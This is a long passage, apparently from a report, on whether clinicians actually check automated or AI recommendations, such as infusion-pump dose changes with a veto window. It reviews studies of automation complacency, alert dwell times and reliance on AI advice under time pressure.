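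Checking an AI summary can take longer, because the reviewer has to compare it with what it summarises. Cheryl Wilkes, an internal medicine doctor at Northwestern, told Mint that she spends half an hour a day checking and editing AI notes of her patients' visits. If she saw twenty patients a day, that would be 90 seconds each. This is also one person's account, and Wilkes was present at the visits. Someone checking a summary of a stranger's hospital stay would have to go back to the record, particularly to find what the summary had left out.

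A hospital can measure some of these times itself. Record systems typically log when a doctor opens and closes parts of a chart, and when a pharmacist opens and approves an order. Dividing a doctor's total chart time by the number of patient encounters gives the average time for chart review, but doesn't show how much longer complicated patients take. The logs also include time when a page is open but nobody is reading it, and leave out time a pharmacist spends on the phone asking why a doctor chose an unusual dose. The time from an order's arrival to its approval includes waiting in the queue, so timing from when the pharmacist opens the order is a more accurate measure of the check.

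### Whether explanations save time

Explanations might shorten a check by showing the clinician where to look. In Wysocki and colleagues' experiment, they were associated with faster agreement, with the median time falling from 48 to 38 seconds. The median time to disagree rose from 61 to 84 seconds, but that increase was not statistically significant. When there was an explanation, disagreeing took significantly longer than agreeing.

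It is hard to say how much of this the explanations caused. The patients with explanations always came second, when clinicians had more practice and perhaps less patience. Clinicians who spent longer on a patient may also have been more likely to find a reason to disagree. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations encourage quick acceptance when they match what the clinician already thinks, and longer reflection when they don't. If so, adding an explanation to a veto message could make people approve doses faster and stop them more slowly.

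Two of the ten cases tested whether clinicians would notice a fact that the model, CORONET, did not take into account. CORONET assesses only how severe COVID-19 is likely to be. One patient, Daniel, had had chemotherapy three days earlier and had developed kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome, a dangerous condition in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. He needed to be in hospital, but the model recommended discharge, and 15 of the 23 clinicians agreed. The other patient, Christine, needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy. Clinicians also had the explanation in her case, and 11 of the 23 wrongly discharged her.

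The explanation may have helped with Christine, but comparing two different patients can't establish that. A chart of the measurements behind a score omits any fact the model didn't use, so a clinician has to notice what is missing. After seeing the explanations, 57% of the clinicians reported no change in their understanding of when and why the model goes wrong, and 17% said they understood this less well.

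Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record where their doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm. There was therefore no clear sign that the doctors turned to the explanations when something seemed wrong.

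They also had little reason to, because the investigators showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe advice for each patient, so the explanations did not indicate which advice was unsafe. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and a doctor could recognise many of them from experience. Better explanations or less obvious errors might have given a different result. The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it, so a survey would be a poor way to measure whether people use the explanations on a veto screen.

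Advice can also make people more confident in wrong answers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one or kept a wrong answer.

An explanation would help the nurse at the pump most if it cited evidence outside the recommendation. The nurse could read "Bed lowered at 3:00; sensor not moved since 23:40" in a few seconds and know exactly what to check. The software could display this message only if it received position data from the bed and the sensor, and with that data it could also hold the dose increase until somebody had levelled the sensor.

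### Four grades of verification cost

Since checks vary so much, a hospital needs to ask what a person would have to find out before stopping a particular action. The examples below are invented, and the last column assumes the person has already noticed the message.

| Verification cost | Proposed action | What the check requires | Could it fit in sixty seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible at a glance | Call the resuscitation team because the heart trace is flat | Seeing that the patient is sitting up and eating, and that a monitor lead has come off | Yes, for someone in the room |
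| One more fact | Raise the noradrenaline because the pressure reading is low | Looking at the height of the sensor | Yes, if the person knows which fact to look for and it is close at hand |
| The whole record | Stop a blood thinner before an operation | Finding out why the patient takes it, and reviewing past clots and bleeds, kidney function, recent procedures and the surgeon's plan | Rarely, unless the person already knows the patient well |
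| Not checkable at the bedside | Start a treatment because a model puts the patient's risk of sepsis at 30% | Finding out whether 30% is the right figure for this patient, which no observation at the bedside can show | No, and a longer window would not help |

Checking the decision about the blood thinner takes a long time because good reasons to stop the drug and to continue it can be in different parts of the record. A surgeon might have written a note to stop it, while a cardiologist wrote in a letter that the patient received a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open) three weeks ago and could have a heart attack without the drug. Someone who finds the surgeon's note first may reasonably think the check is finished. The software could save some of the searching by showing both documents side by side, but the reader would still need to know that no other document mattered.

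A risk score is different because a nurse may find nothing that shows whether it is right. The nurse can confirm the temperature and white cell count behind a 30% risk of sepsis, and can see whether the patient looks ill. But the score wasn't necessarily wrong if the patient never develops sepsis, because seven in ten patients with a correct score of 30% won't. Investigators can only test the model by comparing its scores with what happened to many patients, and they have to do that before a hospital lets it act on any patient.

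Such a score can still be useful if it prompts people to examine the patient. Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California use software that scores every patient each hour to identify those at highest risk. Mint describes a heart failure patient whom the system flagged. Doctors then discovered that he also had a severe respiratory virus and needed steroids for his lungs. They didn't have to verify his score within a minute, because it led them to examine him and they based the treatment on what they found.

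Different errors in the same output can take very different amounts of time to find. In radiotherapy, software can outline a tumour or organ on each slice of a scan. A specialist looking at the right slice can see at a glance that an outline includes half of a neighbouring organ. Deciding whether the tumour extends three millimetres beyond the line may require other scans and the biopsy report, and even those may not settle it. A reviewer with a few seconds per slice might catch the gross error but would miss the subtle one.

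The grade also depends on who is checking. Checking the noradrenaline increase takes only one more fact if the nurse thinks of the sensor. A nurse new to intensive care might search the chart instead and would not find the fault there, however long the window, because nobody wrote down that the bed had moved.

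## Whether people check at all

A nurse may reach the pump with twenty seconds left, know that one look at the sensor would show whether the software's change is sound, and still not look. The last four hundred changes were all sound, so the nurse can't remember a check that found anything wrong.

### How checking declines

Checking takes time and usually turns up nothing. Suppose the pump software is wrong once in 400 proposals, and looking at the sensor and the patient takes thirty seconds. A nurse who checks every proposal will spend an average of 200 minutes for each error found, even if the checks catch every error. Other tasks show results much sooner. For example, a patient in pain feels better soon after getting a painkiller. Nurses also receive many messages besides the pump's. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites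 research in which each critical care patient generated about 100 alerts a day in the electronic record.

People who skip a check rarely see any harm from it. Goh (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, cites an estimate that clinicians in the United States dismissed about 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harms in 2014, about 5.5 million of them inappropriately, and that these inappropriate dismissals led to roughly 196,600 adverse drug events. That is about one event for every 290 dismissals. A doctor could dismiss alerts for months without harming anyone, and might never hear about a dismissal that did cause harm.

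In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency as a matter of attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to those they have to do by hand. If nothing bad happens, they learn that this works and look at the automation less. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to clinical software and describes complacency as partly "learned carelessness". On this account, a nurse can be complacent about the pump and careful about everything else, and may even neglect the pump out of concern for the patient in the next bed.

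### A failing or a sensible use of time

In aviation, "complacency" was a criticism. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports defines it as a "self-satisfaction" that can make people less vigilant because they assume, without justification, that the system is fine (quoted in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*).

The opposing view is that people with limited time are right to check a reliable system less. Janhonen and colleagues note that people have generally found a mental shortcut worth adopting if it saves effort and usually gives the right answer. The American estimate gives this view some support because it implies that more than 90% of clinicians' alert dismissals were correct.

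To settle the dispute in a particular case, an investigator has to find out how often the system is really wrong and compare that with how often people check it. A low rate of checking proves nothing by itself. Nurses who check one proposal in ten may be using their time well if the software is wrong once in 400, but they are almost certainly complacent if it is wrong once in ten. The investigator also has to decide how bad an error would be. A check is worth making if:

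chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check

If the software is wrong in one of every 400 proposals and a check catches four out of five errors, a nurse has to make 500 checks, on average, to catch one error. At thirty seconds each, that takes 250 minutes. Checking every proposal therefore makes sense only if stopping one wrong dose is worth more than 250 minutes of a nurse's time. A hospital might well decide that it is for noradrenaline but not for a vitamin.

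Why nurses skip checks matters to whoever sets the window because the remedies differ. If nurses are complacent, telling them about the errors they missed might get them to check more. But if they have good reasons to skip checks, the hospital needs to make checks quicker or send fewer messages. Until it does, wrong doses will go through when the window closes, even though the nurses are acting reasonably.

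### The founding experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The 1992 report describes in detail an experiment of this design with 24 adults.

Each participant did two tasks by hand, keeping a target centred with a joystick and moving fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, software monitored four gauges, and sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. If the participant missed the fault too, it corrected itself after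 ten seconds.

For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of these participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

The two groups started out detecting faults at similar rates. Participants whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose software had constant reliability. The difference was statistically significant from the second ten-minute block onwards. In the 1993 paper, people also did substantially worse with constant reliability after about twenty minutes.

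The constant group's inattention is hard to defend as a good use of time. The software missed the same number of faults on average in both groups, so the error rate can't explain the gap in detection. Within the constant group, participants whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes were no better at detecting them than those whose software missed two. The participants who caught more faults did just as well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so their extra vigilance did no harm that the investigators measured.

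However, these participants had less reason to be vigilant than a nurse does. The investigators told them to supervise the software but to focus on the two manual tasks, and a missed fault harmed nobody. But the software failed far more often than any hospital would accept in a pump, which should have encouraged people to check it. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still impair performance if a system with 99% reliability failed completely.

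In a second experiment in the 1993 paper, people who had only the gauges to watch detected the faults that the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Competing tasks therefore seem to be a large part of why people miss faults, at least when faults are easier to verify than in the single-task studies that Lyell and Coiera reviewed. A nurse with two patients and a pump that is equally reliable on every shift is in a similar position to the participants who missed the most faults.

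### Warnings, experience and seeing a failure

Warning people that a system can fail does not seem to be enough to make them check it. The investigators in the 1992 experiment told every participant that the software was not completely reliable, and the constant group still missed most of what a more alert group would have caught. Its detection rate stayed low through 100 minutes of use. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it.

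Evidence from hospitals also gives little reason to expect more experienced doctors to check more. Goh found that doctors of every rank, from interns to senior specialists, took similar times to dismiss an alert about urinary catheters. Goh also cites earlier research in which senior doctors read only 17% of their alerts and junior doctors read 78%, and two studies in which seniority didn't affect how often doctors dismissed alerts. Senior doctors may need less of the text to know what an alert is about, so the 17% doesn't prove they are more complacent.

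People may also be unaware that they have become complacent. Janhonen and colleagues describe a randomised study from 2023 in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were associated with being misled by the AI. In interviews, the clinicians denied that it had misled them. Training that asks nurses to recognise their own complacency could run into the same difficulty.

Seeing the system fail helps, but only partly. In the last twenty minutes of the 1992 experiment, the investigators switched the gauge software off completely. The participants with constant software then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group. A complete shutdown is a much stronger lesson than a nurse would get from one wrong dose, and the experiment ended too soon to show how long the improvement would last.

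Varying the software's reliability had the largest effect, but a hospital can't deliberately make its pumps less reliable some of the time. Planting errors for nurses to find might have some of the same effect.

### How long people look at an alert

Much of the evidence on whether clinicians use the time they have comes from pop-up alerts in electronic records, which usually stay on the screen until the clinician responds.

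Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, measured dwell time for 1,226,644 alerts sent to 3,796 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. The investigators left out drug-interaction alerts because they couldn't time them accurately, but McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, timed 25,965 of these at a children's hospital.

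Goh studied a single alert that asked doctors at a hospital campus in Singapore whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. It appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) timed 127 university students as they used a real prescribing system to treat invented patients.

| Study | Alerts | Dwell time |
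|---|---|---|
| Elias and colleagues | All inpatient alerts in the study | Median 2.4 s; 67.4% closed in under 3 s |
| Elias and colleagues | Inpatient alerts about patient safety | Median 5.2 s; middle half 2.3 to 11.7 s |
| Elias and colleagues | All outpatient alerts in the study | Median 3.6 s; 38.8% closed in under 3 s |
| McDaniel and colleagues | Drug interactions | Median 8 s |
| Goh | Urinary catheters | 72.5% dismissed in under 3 s; 13% in under 1 s |
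| Baysari and colleagues | Prescribing errors, half of them false alerts | Median 12 s |

Many of the alerts at Duke needed no more than three seconds of attention. One was a reminder to offer sunglasses to a patient whose eyes were dilated. Patient-safety alerts made up only 4.4% of inpatient alerts, and clinicians kept them open about twice as long as the others.

Even so, five seconds is very short for some of the safety alerts. One 26-word alert warned that a patient had both a blood thinner and an epidural, which together can cause bleeding around the spinal cord, and told the doctor to check with the anaesthetists. Reading it at four words a second takes about six and a half seconds, and half of the safety alerts stayed open for less time than that. Finding out whether the epidural was still in place would take even longer.

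Dwell times also fall as people get used to an alert. When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, doctors took a median of 10 seconds to respond in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. In Singapore, the average time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first catheter alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. Baysari and colleagues found a similar pattern at the children's hospital, where the median was 11 seconds for alerts that appeared only once and 7 seconds for more frequent ones.

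Baysari and colleagues tested whether seeing more alerts makes people spend less time on each one. They told students that the study was about how easy the system was to use, and asked them to work as fast as possible. Each student ordered 60 medicines, and alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the student's group. Then all the students ordered the same 20 medicines and saw the same 10 alerts. The 10% group kept each alert open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds in the 50% group and 10.2 seconds in the 80% group.

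Nearly all of that drop occurred as the number of earlier alerts rose from six to thirty, and another eighteen made little difference. If nurses behave like these students, a pump that sends a few messages per shift could lose much of their attention within a couple of weeks.

The accuracy of earlier alerts made no difference to dwell time. Baysari and colleagues think this was because the students never learned whether their responses were right, so they couldn't tell a good set of alerts from a bad one. A nurse who lets a dose change go through often won't learn whether that was right either, because a patient's pressure can rise or fall for many reasons. A hospital therefore can't assume that nurses will notice when the pump software becomes less accurate and check it more.

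Goh tried to measure habit directly by giving each doctor a score that started at zero and changed after every alert:

new score = old score + rate × (response − old score)

A response counted as 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise. Goh tried rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for how fast a habit formed. At a rate of 0.1, ten dismissals in a row would raise a doctor's score from 0 to about 0.65. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds that the doctor would dismiss the next alert, depending on the rate. The analysis accounted for some doctors dismissing more alerts than others.

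Goh interprets this as a habit that reinforces itself. But a visiting specialist who had decided that catheters were the ward team's responsibility would also dismiss the alert every time and get a high score. The score therefore can't distinguish habit from a deliberate choice. For the same reason, complacency is hard to tell from a sensible use of time.

### What dwell time leaves out

A quick dismissal may mean that the doctor recognised the alert and already knew the answer. Elias and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they think habit explains many of the dismissals that took less than two seconds. The Singapore alert came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record, unless someone had given a reason for keeping the catheter or ordered its removal. Each doctor saw it about eight times per patient on average, so a doctor who had already considered the catheter had little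 reason to read the later alerts.

Spending longer on an alert does not necessarily make the check better. In the experiment by Baysari and colleagues, students who had seen few alerts spent about five seconds longer on each one than those who had seen the most, but were no more accurate. They responded correctly to 86.7% of alerts, compared with 91.1% in the middle group and 86.2% in the group that had seen the most. Time spent on an alert did not predict a correct response. Most of these students had little clinical knowledge, though, and a pharmacist might have benefited more from the extra time.

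People often attribute fast dismissals to "alert fatigue", in which clinicians stop responding properly because they get too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers seldom define it precisely enough to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Only three of the reviews reported how often clinicians were right or wrong to dismiss an alert.

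Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a large, lasting fall from an earlier baseline in the share of alerts that clinicians respond to appropriately. This is a hypothesis that still needs testing, but it has a clear advantage over dwell time or dismissal counts because it accounts for whether the response was right. They also point out that if clinicians dismiss one type of alert much more than others, the cause may be the alert's design, which showing it less often would not fix.

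The name "fatigue" may also be misleading. Half of the clinicians at Duke saw 12 or fewer alerts in a typical month, and the median time spent on inpatient alerts was 49 seconds a month. Elias and colleagues conclude that the problem is probably the interruption, since the alerts take so little time. The busiest 5% of clinicians saw 41% of the alerts, an average of 169 each per month, so a hospital's average could hide a small group who see far more than everyone else.

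### Checking what AI has drafted

Software that drafts replies to patients' messages usually works as a consent arrangement, because nothing goes out until a clinician sends it. But sending a draft unchanged takes very little effort, while checking it means opening the record. The proportion of drafts sent unedited is as hard to interpret as dwell time, because clinicians will leave a draft alone if they read it carefully and find it correct, or if they don't read it at all. Investigators need to seed drafts with errors to tell the two apart.

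Janhonen and colleagues argue that pressure to see more patients tempts clinicians to adopt a recommendation with little or no assessment of their own. They also argue that if nobody could assess a complex AI tool's reasons for a recommendation in a reasonable clinical time, then in practice the software has made the decision, even if the vendor sells it as "decision support" and a clinician approves every output. The size of the problem depends on the task, because a clinician can sometimes check an answer without understanding how the software reached it. For example, the nurse can measure the sensor's height without knowing anything about the pump's algorithm.

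### From alerts to a veto window

None of these alerts treated a patient by itself. A nurse has a stronger reason to look when treatment will start automatically at the end of a veto window, but doesn't have to respond to the message, as they would to a pop-up alert. No published trial has tested a veto window in hospital software, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

The tendency to leave available time unused probably does carry over. Clinicians at Duke could have kept safety alerts open for several minutes, but they closed three-quarters of the inpatient ones within 12 seconds. Extending a window from 60 to 120 seconds would help a nurse who is still walking to the bed or looking for the sensor, but not one who glanced at the message for three seconds and turned back to the other patient.

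The students in Baysari and colleagues' experiment also had 4.5 times higher odds of responding correctly when they should have dismissed the alert and let the order through than when they should have cancelled the order. Baysari and colleagues suggest that dismissing an alert was more rewarding because it let the students complete their list of medicines. A veto window makes it even easier to let an action through, because the nurse doesn't have to click anything.

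Requiring more than a click can make people look at an alert for longer. At Duke, inpatient alerts that required a typed answer or a menu choice stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for those that clinicians could just accept. Elias and colleagues suggest adding such steps to critical alerts. In a veto window, however, a nurse who agrees with the software does nothing, so a required answer would delay only the nurse who wants to stop the dose. If the hospital wants a reason, the pump should display the prompt after "hold" has taken effect.

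## How people judge a recommendation with the clock running

Suppose the nurse does check, and finds that the patient's warm hands and clear speech don't fit the low pressure on the screen. The nurse has to decide which evidence to believe before the dose changes. Time pressure might make the nurse trust the software, because accepting a proposal is quicker than working out how it could be wrong. It might also make the nurse stick with a first impression of the patient. Experiments on other tasks have found both effects.

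### Ten seconds to estimate tumour cells

The closest experiment comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who routinely work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories rely on these estimates because a genetic test can wrongly come back negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

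Each participant first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working program that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

| Measure | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
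| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI made people more accurate overall. The countdown made them less accurate when they worked alone. When they had the AI, their accuracy fell by less, and that drop was not statistically significant.

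Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. They treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. Negative consultations made up about 7% of estimates with or without the countdown, within the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other specialties. But with only 280 estimates in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%.

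The 7% also understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because it is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. Pathologists must have switched in a higher share of the cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

In another 29 cases, correct advice moved a pathologist from the wrong side of 25% to the right one. So when pathologists crossed 25% to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often (38 times) than right. The AI still reduced their average error, which is possible because an estimate can get much closer to the truth without crossing 25%. A hospital that judged pump software by its average accuracy could miss a similar problem around the pressure at which the software changes a dose.

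Some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so the number of pathologists who would have changed their answers anyway is unknown.

### What the reliance figure means

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far a person moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's:

reliance = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance still separating the person from the AI)

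Suppose a pathologist working alone estimates 20%, the AI says 40%, and the pathologist's final answer is 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 points and is still 10 points from the AI, so reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Reliance would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the AI and 1 if they copied it.

In this case, the average reliance without a countdown (0.48) would produce a final answer of 29.6%, and the average with a countdown (0.54) would produce 30.8%. The increase in reliance was statistically significant, but it moves the answer by only 1.2 percentage points when the person and the AI start 20 points apart.

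The formula does not account for the direction of a change. If the pathologist's final answer were 10%, moving away from the AI, reliance would still be 0.25. Any inconsistency between the two rounds therefore counts as some reliance, and hurried people are probably less consistent. A separate analysis avoided this problem by estimating how much weight pathologists gave each source in their final answers. Without the countdown, their own estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. This supports the finding that people relied on the AI more when hurried, though they still gave their own judgement slightly more weight.

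Rosbach and colleagues suggest that errors were larger under the countdown because hurried pathologists followed wrong advice further. But average reliance rose too little to explain the whole increase. A rise of 0.06 would move an answer by only six points even if the person and the AI were 100 points apart, and the average error rose by more than eight. Reliance may have risen much more in the cases where these errors occurred, or the AI's advice may have been worse in them. The difference may also be due to chance, since there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. The researchers did not test it for statistical significance.

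Greater reliance is also not necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research finding that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of their own view. On average, the pathologists moved close to halfway, but they had difficulty telling good advice from bad. They gave the AI less weight when its estimate was worse than their own, but still moved towards it.

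More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level experience scale, so participants with more than 15 years would be about 0.18 below those with less than five. That is three times the effect of the countdown, although the least experienced group had only two participants. People who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, which is a reason not to treat a nurse's confidence as a sign of independent judgment about the proposal.

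In another analysis of the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that pathologists followed the AI more closely when it echoed their own mistake. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. The countdown appeared to weaken this bias even though it increased reliance on the AI overall, possibly because hurried people pay less attention to whether advice fits what they already think. If that applies to nurses, it would help those whose first impression was wrong but hurt the nurse at the pump, whose best clue is that the reading doesn't fit the patient.

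### Why other experiments disagree

Researchers have studied how time pressure affects trust in automation for nearly twenty years, mostly outside medicine. *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) reported that hurried people depend on automation more. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues found the same among people using an automated aid to search for targets in a simulated drone task. The extra dependence improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. They suggested that time pressure might help people who ignore reliable automation too often.

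Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found no such benefit. Their participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, and they did worse with less time whether or not they had the aid. In the other, the advice came after their own inspection, and they did worse with less time only when they had no aid. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance.

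Differences in time pressure may explain part of the disagreement. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, describe the earlier experiments as using "extreme" time pressure. People who barely have time to see the image have little to rely on except the aid, but with 4.5 seconds they can form a hurried opinion and may then use it to reject good advice.

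A hurried person can gain accuracy by following software that is right more often than they are, especially when the target is hard to see. But following it more often makes the results worse if the person would usually be right alone. Time pressure can therefore improve accuracy in one experiment and reduce it in another, even if it changes people's behaviour in the same way in both.

A third difference is whether people see the advice before or after they have made up their own minds. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that suggest this order changes how extra time affects people's decisions. When Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, people were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions if they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation after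 people had made an initial decision, and found that with more time, people were more likely to give up that decision and accept the recommendation.

In both cases, people who were short of time stayed closer to whatever came first, which psychologists call anchoring. This would explain why the countdown increased reliance in the pathology experiment, where the AI's estimate was on the screen and the pathologists had made their own two weeks earlier. It explains Rieger and Manzey's results less well, because their hurried participants seem to have benefited from advice that arrived after their own inspection.

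An override message normally shows the software's proposal first. If anchoring works the same way on a ward, a countdown would make a nurse who has just arrived from another room more likely to accept the dose. A nurse who had examined the patient a minute earlier would already have an opinion, and the countdown might make that nurse more likely to stick to it. Nobody has tested this with nurses, and the participants in the experiments by Rastogi and Cao were not experts in their tasks.

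In the 2021 luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds for each bag and told them that a missing answer would count as "no threat". The bag therefore passed if they did nothing. This resembles a veto arrangement, although the default did not depend on what the automation recommended. Participants uncovered the image a piece at a time with a mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of it they checked. With five seconds, participants were worse at detecting threats than with ten, and they looked at less of the image when the bag contained no threat.

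Rieger and colleagues excluded three other people, all working under the five-second limit, who either didn't respond or didn't uncover any of the images in the second half. This is reasonable for a search experiment, but a hospital testing a veto window would have to include such people in its results, because the dose goes ahead unless someone stops it.

### How far wrong advice sways people without a countdown

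Wrong advice can have a large effect even without time pressure. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to make the system seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

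| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of each gap exists because right suggestions helped. They don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

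These numbers look far worse than the 7% in the pathology experiment mainly because the studies used different denominators. Dratsch and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was wrong, while Rosbach and colleagues divided by all cases. The tasks also differed, because a radiologist can easily accept a neighbouring category on a scale of suspicion, whereas a pathologist had to cross a fixed threshold to count as having switched.

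The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no real AI produced them. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists of every level can follow wrong advice, but not how often they would do so at work.

People react this way to human advice too. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A message from the pump software might sway a nurse much as a confident colleague at the bedside would.

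Training people about AI does not reliably prevent this. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group received the model's ordinary advice. For the other group, the investigators inserted clinically significant errors into the advice for three cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. The course therefore did not eliminate the harm, but because every physician had taken it, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm.

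People can also be misled when software fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment with ten breast-screening readers in the British health service. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The experiment was small, and the researchers had chosen the images to include many AI errors. Still, it points to a failure that an override window can't catch. If the pump software misses a real fall in pressure, no message appears and there is nothing to veto.

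### Thirty seconds in a trauma case

Mastrianni and colleagues tested recommendations in a more urgent setting. They asked 35 clinicians from surgery, emergency medicine and critical care to decide whether injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each of the 12 cases was a video based on a real patient at a children's hospital. A recorded report described the injury, vital signs and examination while a countdown clock ran beside it. The reports averaged about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had 30 more seconds to answer.

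In some cases, clinicians had no AI support. In others, a display collected the important facts as they came up in the report. In the rest, the display also gave a risk score and a recommendation for each treatment when the report ended, which left clinicians about 30 seconds to use the advice. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The cases were deliberately difficult, and without AI support the clinicians made the right decision only about 55% of the time. With both information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high. Information alone made no statistically significant difference. AI support did not make the clinicians slower.

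It is less clear how much of the improvement came from reading the recommendations. Clinicians settled most of their answers while the report was playing, before any recommendation appeared. In the cases that later showed a recommendation, 64% of those early answers were correct, compared with 56% in the cases without AI. Some of this gap may arise because early mistakes that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation no longer counted as early answers. Some of it may also be due to chance.

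Clinicians often failed to use correct advice. The researchers prepared correct recommendations for 306 decisions. In 103 of these, the clinician answered and moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared. In another 69, the clinician saw the correct recommendation and still gave a wrong answer. In 51 of those 69, the clinician had entered the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation and kept it. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one after seeing correct advice only 15 times.

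Wrong recommendations also changed few minds. In 31 decisions, a clinician had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and switched to the wrong answer twice. Among clinicians who had not yet answered when they saw the wrong advice, six chose correctly and six did not. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that hurried people hold on to a decision they have already made, whether right or wrong.

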